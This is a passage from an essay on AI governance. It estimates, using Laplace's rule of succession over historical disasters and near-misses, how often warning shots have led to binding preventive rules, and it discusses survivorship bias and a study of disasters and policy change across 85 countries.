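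*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) notes that private companies lead AI development, whereas governments controlled nuclear technology from the start. It adds that the comparison can still help suggest bold policies, such as an international monopoly over key resources. Researchers have also compared AI with other technologies, and AI Safety Fundamentals' *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* includes a study of how armed forces adopted electricity. Someone who thought AI was more like electricity would expect governments mainly to want more of it.

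### How far the base rate moves

Laplace's rule of succession is a simple way to turn a few cases into a forecast. It estimates the chance of success next time as (successes + 1) / (cases + 2). Adding one success and one failure prevents a small sample from giving a forecast of 0 or 100 percent. Five of the eight events in the second table led to binding preventive rules of some kind, so the formula gives 6/10, or 60 percent, though other reasonable choices give different results.

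| What counts | Successes | Cases | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any binding prevention | 5 | 8 | 60% |
| The same, counting COVID-19 as a success | 6 | 8 | 70% |
| The same as the first row, plus ozone (success) and Chelyabinsk (failure) | 6 | 10 | 58% |
| The same as the first row, with the three reactor accidents as one case | 3 | 6 | 50% |
| The same as the previous row, without Cuba | 2 | 5 | 43% |
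| Binding international prevention only | 1 | 8 | 20% |
| International only, plus ozone and Chelyabinsk | 2 | 10 | 25% |
| International only, without Cuba | 0 | 7 | 11% |

There are good reasons for each change. Congress barred some research funding abroad in 2022, and the wider American restrictions came only a few months after the five-year mark, so COVID-19 could be counted either way. The three reactor accidents involved the same technology and often the same institutions, so they are hardly independent. The treaty that followed the Cuban missile crisis banned nuclear tests, not the placement of missiles near an enemy's coast.

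The estimate ranges from 43 to 70 percent for any binding prevention and from 11 to 25 percent for international prevention. The definition of success therefore affects the estimate more than any single case does. Someone who agreed with Soares that only an adequate response counts might find no successes among the eight cases, which would make the estimate 10 percent.

### Events that nobody remembers

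All these estimates are probably too high, because people remember the events that changed something. Before Three Mile Island, few people outside the industry had heard of the stuck valve at Davis-Besse in 1977. In July 2019 astronomers discovered an asteroid at least 60 metres wide on the day it passed inside the Moon's orbit. They discovered another in June 2020 only after it had gone by, and NASA's Office of Inspector General puts the energy of an impact at 200 megatons of TNT. Neither asteroid appears on the usual lists of warning shots.

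Nobody knows how many comparable events led to no preventive rules and are missing from the table. Ten such events would lower the 60 percent estimate to 30 percent, and 30 would lower it to 15 percent.

One way around this problem is to study every disaster in a given period, including the forgotten ones. Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021), in *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*, did this for floods, storms and other natural hazards in 85 countries. They used an international disaster database to compare each country's deaths, losses and number of events from 2007 to 2011 with its long-term average. Then they looked at how far the country's policies for reducing disaster risk had improved by 2011–2015, on a scale from 1 to 5.

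Countries that suffered more frequent or more severe disasters than usual did not improve their policies more than other countries, and if anything improved slightly less. About three quarters of all the countries reported some improvement, so anyone who looked only at the hardest-hit countries would have found many reforms and might have credited the disasters for them.

Governments scored their own progress, which makes the data less reliable, and natural hazards are only a rough guide to dangerous technologies. The averages also don't show how much countries differed. Chile and Japan are both rich countries that had unusually costly disasters in those years, but Chile's score rose by 0.85 points while Japan's hardly changed.
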